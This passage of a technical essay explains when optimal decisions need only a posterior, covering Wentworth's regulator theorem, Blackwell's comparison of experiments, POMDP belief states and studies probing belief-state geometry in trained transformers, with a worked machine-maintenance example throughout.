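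A third experiment uses iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The sample has 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images per species. Each network starts from ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on the general collection ImageNet, and is then trained to identify the family, the genus or the species. Its internal layers have 64 units (narrow) or 512 (wide). The probe accuracies below are averages over five runs.

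| Further training | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| Family, narrow | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Family, wide | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Genus, wide | 77.2% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Species, narrow | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |
| Species, wide | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |

The wide family network retains a good deal of information about species that it doesn't need. This information came from the earlier training on ImageNet, since the network already reached 46.2% for species before it learned about families. Learning families removed a little of it. The narrow family network lost much more, and its size alone can't explain the loss, because a species network of the same size reached 51.5%.

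This experiment is a looser test of the theory than the synthetic ones because it changes the outcome that the network predicts, from family to species, instead of comparing losses for the same outcome. It does show that finer predictions can serve a coarser task. Adding up the wide species network's predicted probabilities for the species in each family identifies the correct family 81.4% of the time.

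### The good regulator theorem

An owner who doesn't yet know the price of a repair cannot reduce the dial reading to "run" or "repair". Whether the owner must then keep the whole posterior is close to an old question in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that controlling a system well requires a model of it. They thought the result would give neurophysiology a theoretical basis by showing what a brain must do to keep an animal alive.

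"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a system in some state s and a regulator that responds with r, which together determine an outcome. It defines an optimal regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which rewards predictable outcomes whether or not they are good. The paper proves that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of s.

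The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Shifting probability in that state from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can use just one of them, which makes its response a function of the state.

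"A function of the state" is a very weak notion of a model. Suppose the state is whether the machine would break down today. An owner who always repairs it makes "no breakdown" certain, so the outcome has zero entropy and the owner is an optimal regulator. But "always repair" is a constant function of the state, so it contains no information about the machine.

In 2021 John Wentworth listed further problems in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The original proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Even if the regulator sees only indirect evidence, the theorem shows only that it behaves like one that first infers the state, not that it infers the state internally. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators can be just as successful, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for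 Embodied Agents*, conclude that the original theorem covers only some good regulators. They prove a different theorem, which shows that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs may be trivial, as in their example of a doorstop, which does its job although its supposed beliefs never change.

### Wentworth's theorem

Wentworth changes the problem so that the regulator must store information. It sees an observation x and keeps a summary m(x). Later it receives a second message, which determines the task τ, and it must choose an action using only the summary and the task. In the same way, the owner reads the dial in the evening, writes a note, and learns the price of a repair the next morning, when the dial is no longer available. Assume that the outcome depends on x only through the latent state, and that the price gives the owner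 no information about wear.

For each observation there is an optimal *strategy*, a list that gives the best action for every possible task:

σₓ(τ) = the action a that minimises Σ_z ρ_τ(a, z) π(z | x),

where ρ_τ is the state-conditional loss in task τ. Assume for now that the minimiser is always unique. Observations with the same posterior therefore have the same strategy.

The next step requires a rich enough set of tasks, which Wentworth defines as one where any two observations with different posteriors have different best actions in at least one task. Different posteriors then always have different optimal strategies, so the strategy determines the posterior. The decision maker must be able to follow the optimal strategy using the summary, so the summary determines the strategy and therefore the posterior.

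It remains to show that the summary contains nothing else. Because the posterior is a function of the summary, the summary's entropy is at least that of the posterior. The two are equal only if the summary is also a function of the posterior. The posterior itself would be a good enough summary, so a summary with the least possible information must match it one to one:

m(x) = m(x′) exactly when π(· | x) = π(· | x′).

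With the dial, two possible prices are enough. If a repair may cost either 15 or 20, the strategies are as follows.

| Dial | Posterior probability of worn | Best action at a price of 15 | Best action at a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.1 | run | run |
| middle | 0.25 | repair | run |
| high | 0.5 | repair | repair |

All three strategies differ, so the owner has to store the full 1.36 bits. To separate every pair of posteriors that any instrument might produce, the owner's possible prices would have to be spread densely between 5 and 60, the expected losses from running a machine known to be sound and one known to be worn.

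A single task can also require the whole posterior. If the owner has to announce a probability of wear the next morning and is scored by log loss, any difference in the posterior changes the best announcement.

### How much depends on each condition

If the owner can tolerate a slightly higher expected loss, a shorter note is enough. Suppose the two prices are equally likely and the owner writes down only "high" or "not high". The owner's only mistake is then to run the machine after a middle reading when a repair costs 15, which adds 3.75 to the expected loss on those mornings. The average increase over all mornings is 0.45, about 3% of the lowest possible cost, and the shorter note saves more than half of the memory.

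In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces exact optimality with low average regret, mainly for agents that act over time. The basic step concerns a single bet on one of two sides, exactly one of which will win. Regret is the shortfall in the chance of winning, as a fraction of the best possible chance. If the better side wins 90% of the time, an agent with a regret of 5% picks the wrong side at most 5.6% of the time. If the better side wins only 55% of the time, an agent with the same regret can pick the wrong side up to 27.5% of the time. An agent that performs well but imperfectly must therefore make the distinctions that matter a lot, but can blur the others.

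The argument depends on the task arriving after the observation is gone. If the owner knows the price while looking at the dial, they can just write "run" or "repair" in the note. If they act at once, they need no note, only a card listing an action for each reading and price. So the theorem doesn't imply that a system that reacts immediately to what it observes has stored a posterior.

Without a penalty on memory use, the owner can store the raw observation. With the original gauge, this would mean recording whether the reading was x1 or x2, a distinction the posterior doesn't contain. Rich tasks guarantee that the posterior can be computed from the summary, but a memory penalty is needed to keep other information out of it.

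Even then, the match is only one to one. The notes "A", "B" and "C" would be a minimal summary of the dial, but nobody could turn them into probabilities without knowing the prior and the likelihoods. In the comments on the essay, Wentworth says he is more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the internal structure of the system, which this theorem does not address.

The *rich tasks* condition is the most demanding. A commenter on the essay points out that a difference in the posterior must change the best action, so it isn't enough for the state to be relevant to the tasks. A rise in the probability of wear from 0.3 to 0.5 makes running the machine much more expensive, but at prices of 15 and 20 the owner would repair at either probability. Another commenter doubts that a neural network's training data would ever be varied enough to make every such difference matter, and suggests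 that a network retains whatever has affected its performance so far. That seems a more plausible description of a trained network, but it is a much weaker claim than the theorem.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that an agent with a single goal doesn't need to model the rest of the environment if it can predict how much utility each policy would bring. In a reply, Wentworth endorses this view for the original theorem and "at least somewhat" for the revised one. The two positions are compatible because the revised theorem requires the full posterior only when later tasks can depend on all of it.

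The uniqueness assumption matters less. Wentworth says the conclusion holds without it, though the proof takes more work. For any two different posteriors, there must then be at least one task in which they share no optimal action. If they share one in every task, the decision maker may be able to merge them, as the owner could when a repair cost 18.75.

### Comparing observations for every loss

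The largest set of tasks contains every loss. David Blackwell studied this case, starting from a comparison that Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had introduced. In his terminology, an *experiment* is a source of observations, described by how often it gives each reading in each state. The gauge and the dial are both experiments. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, the decision maker can achieve with it any list of expected losses (one for each state) that they can achieve with the other.

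In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) replaces each observation with the posterior it would give under a uniform prior over states. This does not change which lists of losses are achievable, because the posterior is a sufficient statistic. An experiment's value for decisions therefore depends only on how often it produces each posterior. Two instruments with different displays are interchangeable if they produce the same posteriors with the same frequencies.

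With finitely many states and readings, there are three equivalent ways to say that experiment P is more informative than experiment Q. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives short proofs.

- P does at least as well as Q in every decision problem.
- Someone who sees only P's readings can imitate Q by randomising, without knowing the state. This is called *garbling*.
- P's posteriors are a *mean-preserving spread* of Q's, meaning that one can get from Q's posteriors to P's by adding random shifts that average zero from every starting point.

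The gauge is more informative than the dial. The owner can imitate the dial using the gauge reading. After x1 or x2, the owner writes "low" with probability 0.8 and "middle" with probability 0.2. After x3, the owner writes "low", "middle" or "high" with probabilities 0.175, 0.325 and 0.5. These invented readings occur at the same rates as the dial's, whether the machine is worn or sound. If a middle dial reading puts the owner's posterior at 0.25, then learning the gauge reading would move it up to 1/2 with probability 13/30 or down to 1/17 with probability 17/30. The average of the new posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is still 0.25.

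The dial produces three different posteriors and the gauge only two, so storing the dial's posterior takes more memory (1.36 bits against 0.90), even though the dial is less useful. A posterior's size in memory is thus a poor guide to how much it helps with decisions.

Many pairs of experiments are not comparable. For example, an alarm might go off for half of worn machines and never for sound ones. The probability of wear is then 1 when it goes off and 1/9 when it doesn't. The table shows the lowest expected loss per morning with each instrument.

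| Price of a repair | No instrument | Dial | Gauge | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 16 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 13 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 |

The gauge is never worse than the dial. It is more useful than the alarm when repairs are cheap, because it is better at showing that a machine is probably sound. The alarm is more useful when repairs are expensive and the owner wants to be nearly certain of wear. Neither the gauge nor the alarm is more informative than the other, so which one to buy depends on the price of repairs.

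The imitation argument used for the warning light shows that garbling cannot help. It is harder to prove the converse, that if P does at least as well as Q in every problem, then Q is a garbling of P. Börgers proves it with an imaginary game between a forger, who chooses a way to imitate Q using P, and a critic, who chooses a decision rule for Q's readings with losses between 0 and 1. The critic wants the imitation to have a higher total loss than the real Q. Since P does at least as well in every problem, the forger can answer each of the critic's choices with an imitation whose total loss is no higher than Q's. Because the game has an equilibrium, a single imitation achieves this against all of the critic's choices.

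If this imitation produced some reading too often in some state, the critic could set the loss at 1 for that reading in that state and at 0 everywhere else, and the imitation would fail. So it produces no reading too often in any state. Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, it produces none too rarely either, so the imitation is exact.

In 1951 Blackwell proved this converse only for two states and wrote that the general case was unsolved. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, according to Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), which gives a new proof without that restriction.

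With two states, the posterior is a single probability, and any convex function of it is approximately a straight line plus a sum of functions that are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. Each of these functions corresponds to a choice between two actions. So to find out whether one instrument is more informative about wear than another, it is enough to compare them on "run or repair" at every possible price.

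Blackwell's theorem also implies that a summary must be a sufficient statistic if it is to allow optimal decisions in every problem. A summary is a garbling of the observation. If it merges two observations with different posteriors, it replaces those posteriors with their average. This reduces the spread of the posteriors and raises the expected loss in some decision problem, such as forecasting the latent state under squared error.

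### Training on too few tasks

Nobody trains a system on every loss. Wang and Zhang showed that training cannot separate two posteriors if each action has the same expected loss under both on every training task, even if a later task depends on the difference.

A posterior over n states has n − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. The expected utility of each action in each task is one linear measurement of the posterior. If there are fewer than n − 1 independent measurements, some different posteriors become indistinguishable.

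In the heat example, the posterior over worn, sound-and-hot and sound-and-cool has two free numbers, but breakdowns measure only one. Running has expected losses of 60, 30 and 5 in these states. Increasing the first probability by 5 parts, decreasing the second by 11 and increasing the third by 6 leaves the expected loss of running unchanged, because

5 × 60 − 11 × 30 + 6 × 5 = 0.

This is why the posteriors (1/12, 11/12, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) give the same breakdown probability. A dealer's question about wear would supply the missing measurement.

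Training that rewards only the right choice of action can leave even more posteriors merged. At a price of 20, an owner who only has to choose between running and repairing gains nothing by separating the dial's low and middle readings, because the expected losses of running, 10.5 and 18.75, are both below 20. An owner who also has to budget for breakdowns would need to separate them. Nayebi makes the corresponding point about agents, that no theorem can guarantee they distinguish states their goals never test.

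Wang and Zhang compared five training objectives for a simulator on synthetic data. The error on the training task was between 0.028 and 0.030 for all five, so it was almost no help in identifying which simulator had learned the hidden state. On tasks that depended on that state, the simulator that learned only to predict how the visible field develops scored 0.61, while one that also learned the posterior explicitly with the full set of tasks scored 0.84. Part of this advantage came from the labels for the hidden state that the better simulator had during training.

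Their remedy relies on log loss because, when a network predicts the hidden label, only the true posterior over labels minimises its expected log loss, whatever the later tasks are. To test whether such a posterior can be reused for a new task that depends on the same labels, they trained a network to predict only the hidden state, froze it, and then trained a small additional component on 10% of the new task's data. This achieved 96.4% of the improvement they obtained from a network trained on the other three tasks.

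## Does the result hold for a sequence of decisions?

So far, we have treated each decision about the machine separately. If the same machine stays in service, an action today changes its condition tomorrow, and old readings remain evidence about that condition. The result still holds when the total loss is the sum of the losses in each period. The best action then depends on the past only through the *belief state*, the posterior over the current latent state given all observations and actions so far.

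### A machine that wears out

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has latent states, actions and observations, and four ingredients connect them:

- a prior over the first state,
- transition probabilities P(z′ | z, a) for the next state,
- observation probabilities P(x′ | z′, a) for the next observation, and
- the expected cost ρ(a, z) of taking action a in state z for one period.

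The history at time t is h = (x₁, a₁, x₂, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜ), and a *policy* maps each history to an action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the cost, the next state and the next observation are independent of the earlier history. This is the screening-off condition applied at every step.

For the result to hold over a sequence of decisions, the latent state must include any unknown properties of the environment that affect later decisions, as well as the physical state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the history can be useful even to an agent that sees the physical state, because past transitions help to identify an unknown environment. For example, an owner who doesn't know how fast machines wear out needs a posterior over the wear rate as well as the current wear.

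Suppose the owner checks one machine every month. A sound machine becomes worn with probability 0.1 a month, and a worn one stays worn until someone repairs it. A repair makes the machine sound for that month, after which it can wear again before the next check. The monthly costs are the earlier ones: 60 for running a worn machine, 5 for running a sound one and 20 for a repair. The machine stands at a remote site, and the owner hears about breakdowns only after the last month. (If the news came sooner, each breakdown would be a further observation and would belong in the history.)

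### The belief update

Let b be the belief state after history h. The owner takes action a and then sees x′. By the definition of conditional probability, the new belief is

b′(z′) = P(z′, x′ | h, a) / P(x′ | h, a).

Split the numerator by the current state z. The Markov property removes h from the transition and from the observation, which leaves

P(z′, x′ | h, a) = P(x′ | z′, a) Σ_z P(z′ | z, a) b(z).

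The update therefore has two steps. The owner first predicts how the machine has changed, and then corrects the prediction with Bayes' theorem:

b̄(z′) = Σ_z P(z′ | z, a) b(z),

b′(z′) = P(x′ | z′, a) b̄(z′) / Σ_z″ P(x′ | z″, a) b̄(z″).

As in the one-step case, the derivation assumes that the choice of action reveals nothing about the state beyond what h does, which is true if the owner chooses on the basis of h. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives the general reason. The joint probability of a hidden path and a history is a product of environment terms and policy terms. The policy terms depend only on the history, so they cancel when we divide by the probability of the history to get the posterior. They would not cancel if the mechanic who also listened to the engine chose the actions, because those choices could depend on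 the hidden state even given h.

Suppose the belief in wear is 0.5 and the owner lets the machine run. The predicted probability of wear is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the next reading is x3, the new belief is

(0.55 × 0.8) / (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2) = 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83.

| Action at a belief of 0.5 | Predicted belief | Belief after x1 | Belief after x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
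| repair | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The same reading leads to quite different beliefs depending on what the owner did the month before, so the history must include the owner's actions.

The prediction step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper left it out. Here, leaving it out would mean treating the machine as if it never aged, which would give 0.8 instead of 0.83 after x3, and 0.2 instead of 0.23 after x1.

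### Why the belief state is enough

Let Vₜ(h) be the lowest expected total cost from month t to the final month T, given history h. After the final month there is nothing left to pay, so V_{T+1} = 0. Because costs add up, the money already spent is a constant that no later action can change, and

Vₜ(h) = minₐ { E[ρ(a, Zₜ) | h] + E[Vₜ₊₁(Hₜ₊₁) | h, a] },

where Hₜ₊₁ is next month's history, including a reading the owner has not yet seen. The proof uses two facts.

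**Immediate cost.** As in the one-step case, the expected cost of this month's action depends on the history only through the belief, because E[ρ(a, Zₜ) | h] = Σ_z ρ(a, z) b(z).

Given the action, the distribution of next month's belief also depends on the history only through the current belief. The next reading x′ has probability Σ_z′ P(x′ | z′, a) b̄(z′), which we can compute from b and a. We then compute b′ from b, a and x′.

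The proof is by induction backwards from the last month. V_{T+1} is zero, so it is a function of the belief. If Vₜ₊₁ is a function vₜ₊₁ of next month's belief, then the second term in the braces is an average of vₜ₊₁(b′). This average depends only on b and a, by the fact about the next belief, and so does the first term. The minimum over actions is therefore a function vₜ(b), and the minimising action also depends only on b if the owner breaks ties in a fixed order. By induction this holds in every month, so the owner can discard the history and keep only the belief and the number of months left.

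Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this argument. They trace the belief-state method to Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work, which turned a partially observed problem into a fully observed one whose state is the belief. In 1973, Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik published an algorithm for finite problems, and many later algorithms build on it. These algorithms use the fact that the graph of vₜ consists of finitely many flat pieces. Even so, the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of latent states in the worst case.

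The proof assumes that the total cost is a plain sum of the costs at each step. If the owner instead wants to minimize the chance of exceeding a yearly budget, the best decision also depends on how much they have spent so far. The proof also assumes a single controller who remembers enough to compute the belief.

Chattopadhayay and Halder apply the theorem to agents built on large language models, which usually choose actions by reading a growing log of what has happened. Such a model can choose different actions for two logs with the same posterior because the logs are worded differently. To prevent this, they use a separate program to compute the belief state and show the model only that state instead of the log. This improved the agent's returns and made its decisions more consistent on two test problems. Their claim that any optimal policy must be a function of the belief is too strong,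 because ties allow exceptions, as they do for a single decision. The theorem guarantees that some optimal policy depends only on the belief, but not that the language model will find it.

### Paying for information

With one decision, the owner repaired whenever the probability of wear was above 3/11, or 27%. With two months left, that threshold is wrong.

Let q be the predicted probability of wear at the start of the last month. If q is between about 0.09 and 0.6, the best plan for that month is to repair only after x3, at an expected cost of 8 + 20q. (At q = 0.2 this gives the 12 found earlier.) Running the machine now at belief p leads to q = 0.1 + 0.9p, and repairing it now leads to q = 0.1. The expected totals over the two months are

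run: 5 + 55p + 8 + 20(0.1 + 0.9p) = 15 + 73p,

repair: 20 + 8 + 20 × 0.1 = 30.

Repairing is now better when p is above 15/73, or about 21%. The threshold has fallen because a repair this month also lowers next month's expected cost.

Now suppose the owner can buy a sensor for 4. It has no effect this month, but it shows the machine's exact condition at the next check. The last month then costs 20 if the machine is worn and 5 if it is sound, or 5 + 15q on average. The two-month total for running with the sensor is 15.5 + 68.5p.

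| Belief in wear | Run | Run with sensor | Repair | Best with two months left | Best with one month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 30 | run | run |
| 0.20 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 30 | run with sensor | run |
| 0.23 | 32.1 | 31.5 | 30 | repair | run |

With one month left, the sensor is never worth buying. With two months left, it is worth buying when the belief is between 11% and 21%, where the owner is unsure enough for the reading to matter but not worried enough to repair at once. The calculation needs no separate term for the value of information, which enters through v₂, the lowest expected cost of the last month. As before, and for the same reason, this cost is concave in the belief.

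In some problems, gathering information is most of the task. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a simple test called Car–Flag, in which the reward lies at one end of a track and a hidden bit determines which end. The car can learn the bit only by driving to a region between the two ends. There are three possible beliefs (undecided, left and right). When the belief is "undecided", a good policy sends the car to learn the bit, which it has no reason to do when the belief is "left" or "right".

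### Summaries other than the belief state

The proof used only two properties of the belief, so any other summary with those properties would also work. Subramanian and colleagues call such a summary an *information state*. For each action, it must determine the expected immediate cost and the distribution of its own next value. The whole history and the belief state both qualify, but some other information states are smaller or easier to compute.

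One of their examples is a maintenance problem much like the owner's, but without a gauge. The agent can run the machine or pay to inspect it. The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then together form an information state. For the owner's machine, the belief in wear would be 10% one month after a repair, 19% after two months and 27% after three. The count of months determines the belief, so it contains at least as much information as the belief does. But the owner can track the count without knowing the wear rate, and could learn by trial and error how many months to wait.

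Other information states are coarser than the belief. If part of the latent state evolves independently and never affects losses, the agent can ignore it, even if it makes up most of what the agent observes. Subramanian and colleagues compare this to a television showing noise, which an agent doesn't need to predict to act optimally.

A *predictive state* describes the situation without mentioning latent states. It is a list of probabilities for *tests*, where a test's probability is the chance of certain observations if the agent carries out a given sequence of actions. One test is enough for the machine. If the owner runs the machine, the next reading is x3 with probability 0.26 + 0.54p, which determines the belief p. Suppose machines also came in red and blue, and the owner could neither see the colour nor be affected by it. The belief over the four latent states would then have three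 free numbers, while the predictive state would still have one. Predictive states need not determine costs, though, as the earlier oil level example showed.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, found the smallest summary of an uncontrolled process's past that predicts its future as well as the whole past does. They put two pasts in the same *causal state* if every possible future has the same probability after either one, so the causal state predicts as well as the past itself. A summary that merged pasts from two different causal states would predict worse, because its forecast would be a mixture of two different distributions, and a mixture has higher entropy than the average of its components. Every equally good summary must therefore keep the causal states apart, except on pasts with total probability zero. In the terms of *What Is a Macrostate?*, the causal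 states are the coarsest partition of histories that captures all the available information about the observations.

In the two-state system from the discussion of sufficient statistics, if the switching probability is known, all pasts that end in 1 form one causal state and all pasts that end in 0 form another, however long they are. If the switching probability is 1/2, every future symbol is a fair coin flip and the two causal states merge into one. The causal state also has an update rule like the belief's, because the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time.

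An agent that has to learn from data will rarely find an exact information state. Subramanian and colleagues therefore define an *approximate information state*, which predicts the immediate cost to within ε and the distribution of its own next value to within δ. Working backwards as before, they show that the error in the predicted total cost is at most αₜ, where

αₜ = ε + κₜ₊₁δ + αₜ₊₁, with α_{T+1} = 0.

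The factor κₜ₊₁ reflects how much the remaining cost can vary, and it equals half the range of that cost if δ is a sum of absolute differences in probability. A policy based on the summary costs at most 2αₜ more than the best policy based on the full history. For the owner with two months left, the last month's expected cost lies between 5 and 20, so κ is 7.5. If ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02, then α₁ = 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.55, and using the summary adds at most 1.1 to the owner's total expected cost.

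### When a point estimate is enough

The agent can replace the whole belief with its mean when the state evolves linearly, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic. Engineers call this the LQG problem, and Subramanian and colleagues list the mean as its information state.

A small case shows why. Let z be a room's distance from its target temperature. A heater setting a moves it to z′ = z + a + w, where w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The cost is a² + z′². If the belief has mean m and variance S, the expected cost is

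a² + (m + a)² + S + σ².

The last two terms don't depend on the action, so the best setting is a = −m/2, the same as if the temperature were known to be m. Uncertainty about the temperature raises the expected loss but doesn't change the best setting.

Over many steps the agent has to know that its actions won't change future uncertainty either. In the Gaussian case they don't. If a thermometer has error variance τ², the variance of the belief after the next reading is

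S′ = 1 / (1/(S + σ²) + 1/τ²).

This formula doesn't include the reading or the heater setting, so the agent can compute the whole sequence of variances in advance and needs to track only the mean. It also has no reason to choose an action in order to learn more, because it learns the same amount from every action.

The machine example meets none of these conditions. "Probably sound" is the right point estimate at beliefs of both 0.06 and 0.23, but with two months left the owner should run the machine at 0.06 and repair it at 0.23.

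### Must a good agent carry beliefs?

The theorem shows that a belief state is enough, but not whether an agent could do well without one. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, needs to hold only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. The paper identifies this part as the gradient of the value function, meaning how the best achievable result changes with the state. An agent with one fixed goal might therefore remember much less than a full posterior.

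Nayebi asks what an agent must remember if it does well on many goals. As in Wentworth's theorem, the tasks are not fixed in advance, but Nayebi's agent may randomise and its history keeps growing.

The goals are bets on tests. An agent with history h receives a test, such as "run the machine, and the next reading will be x3", and bets for or against it. The actions in the test are then carried out and the bet is settled. The bet itself has no effect on the environment. Suppose the better side wins with probability 1/2 + m, where m is the *margin*. Choosing the worse side reduces the chance of winning by 2m, so an agent that chooses it with probability w has a regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance, of

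w × 2m / (1/2 + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

The earlier figures for a single bet came from this formula. Averaging it over histories and tests gives Nayebi's first theorem for partially observed environments. If the average regret is at most r, then wrong bets with margins of at least γ make up at most a fraction r / c(γ) of all bets, where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ). With an average regret of 3% and a margin of 0.3, the limit is 4%.

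The theorem about memory compares two histories that end in the same observation. If the agent's choice depends on the history only through its memory, and its memory is the same after both histories, then the agent bets for the test with the same probability each time. If the right bet is "for" after one history and "against" after the other, the two probabilities of a wrong bet therefore add up to 1. When both margins are at least γ, the average regret over the pair is at least c(γ)/2.

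The owner's machine provides such a pair. Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 and the next reading is x3. If the owner ran the machine in between, the belief is now 0.83, and another month of running will show x3 with probability 0.71. If the owner repaired it, the belief is 0.31 and the probability is 0.43. Someone who remembers only the latest reading has to bet the same way in both cases. Their best option is always to bet on x3, which loses nothing in the first case and 26% of the best possible chance of winning in the second, for an average regret of 13%. Anyone with a lower average regret on this pair must remember something about what happened before that reading.

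An agent can win bets of this kind without knowing the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four latent states, in which the best bet on every test is the same in both after a certain history, although some of the probabilities differ. So even if the agent bet perfectly, no one could work out the probabilities from its bets.

Harder goals close this gap by making the agent choose between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning. An ideal agent prefers the test whenever its probability is above λ, so the λ at which the agent switches reveals that probability. With K evenly spaced values of λ and an average regret of r, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.5%, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.11. With a single lottery, the bound on this error is 0.5 even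 for a perfect agent, no better than always guessing 1/2.

These results assume that the environment is finite, that the agent accepts arbitrary bets as goals, and that the evaluation includes enough tests with clear answers on both sides. Without the last assumption, an agent that always bet the same way could have low regret and remember nothing. As with Wentworth's theorem, an agent could also meet the requirement by storing its whole history. Nayebi shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and their memories hold no unnecessary distinctions, then their memories match up to a relabelling.

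### Belief states inside trained networks

Most of the evidence on whether real networks compute anything like a posterior comes from networks that predict sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on symbols from *hidden Markov models*. These are POMDPs without actions or rewards, so they could compute the correct belief state after every sequence. They looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to that belief.

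The first process, Mess3, has three latent states and three symbols. Its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 internal dimensions reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of inputs the researchers had not used to fit it. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map to those instead, it sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

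Mess3 can't be used to test whether the network represents more than its next prediction, because the process's belief states and next-symbol probabilities carry the same information. Shai and colleagues could test this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. They compared distances between the network's internal representations with distances between the true beliefs and found an R², the share of variation that a fit explains, of 0.95. The R² was only 0.31 when they used distances between next-symbol predictions instead. The network had kept distinctions that didn't affect its next prediction but would affect later ones. These distinctions were spread over several layers, and no single layer contained them all.

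Those networks had been trained only on such sequences. In 2025 Dai and colleagues showed that ordinary language models can predict them from the prompt alone. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, then looked for the beliefs in the models' activations. They gave six open models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. For each sequence they fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. The best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

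A high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because activity from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it also gave surprisingly high values for most families of processes. Part of the fit therefore comes from recent letters alone. Better evidence is that, for two of the four families, the activity predicted the belief better than even the true next-letter probabilities did. Across processes, the size of this advantage closely followed the amount the theory predicted.

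Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activity that encoded the belief at the last ten positions with the encoding of a different belief. When they did this in the later layers, the model's prediction moved towards the one that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is evidence that the models use the information, which decoding alone can't show. It is uncertain which part of the information they use, because the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief. Changing the belief changes those probabilities too, and that could explain the shift in the output. The researchers had also chosen processes that the models predicted well.

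Decoding a belief from a network doesn't show that the network represents the belief itself, because it may represent some other quantity from which a linear map can recover the belief. Nor does decoding show how the network computes the belief, and Shai and colleagues say that they did not test for a mechanism that carries out Bayesian updating. Their paper also mentions a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require a linear code, although training tends to produce one.

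An agent may not act on the information it has. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, as it moved through a small maze to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They decoded its apparent belief about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in expected value, under the decoded belief, between the best action and the one the model chose.

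Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The decoded belief became less certain over the same interval, its entropy rising from 1.49 to 2.09. Reasoning seems to have brought the actions closer to the beliefs without making the beliefs more certain. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

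The maze was fully visible, so these beliefs reflect how well the model read the map and are not posteriors over anything hidden. The gap also depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may come from errors in those values. Interventions gave a clearer result. When the researchers transplanted reasoning text from another decision, the model's action usually changed to match, but editing the internal activity from which they could decode information had only a limited effect.

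## When does the observation matter even though the posterior is known?

Besides screening-off, the proof relies on three assumptions: the loss depends only on the action and the outcome, the same actions are available after every reading, and the objective is separable. If any of these three fails, the owner may need the reading as well as the posterior, even when wear screens off the reading perfectly.

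### Losses and actions that depend on the reading

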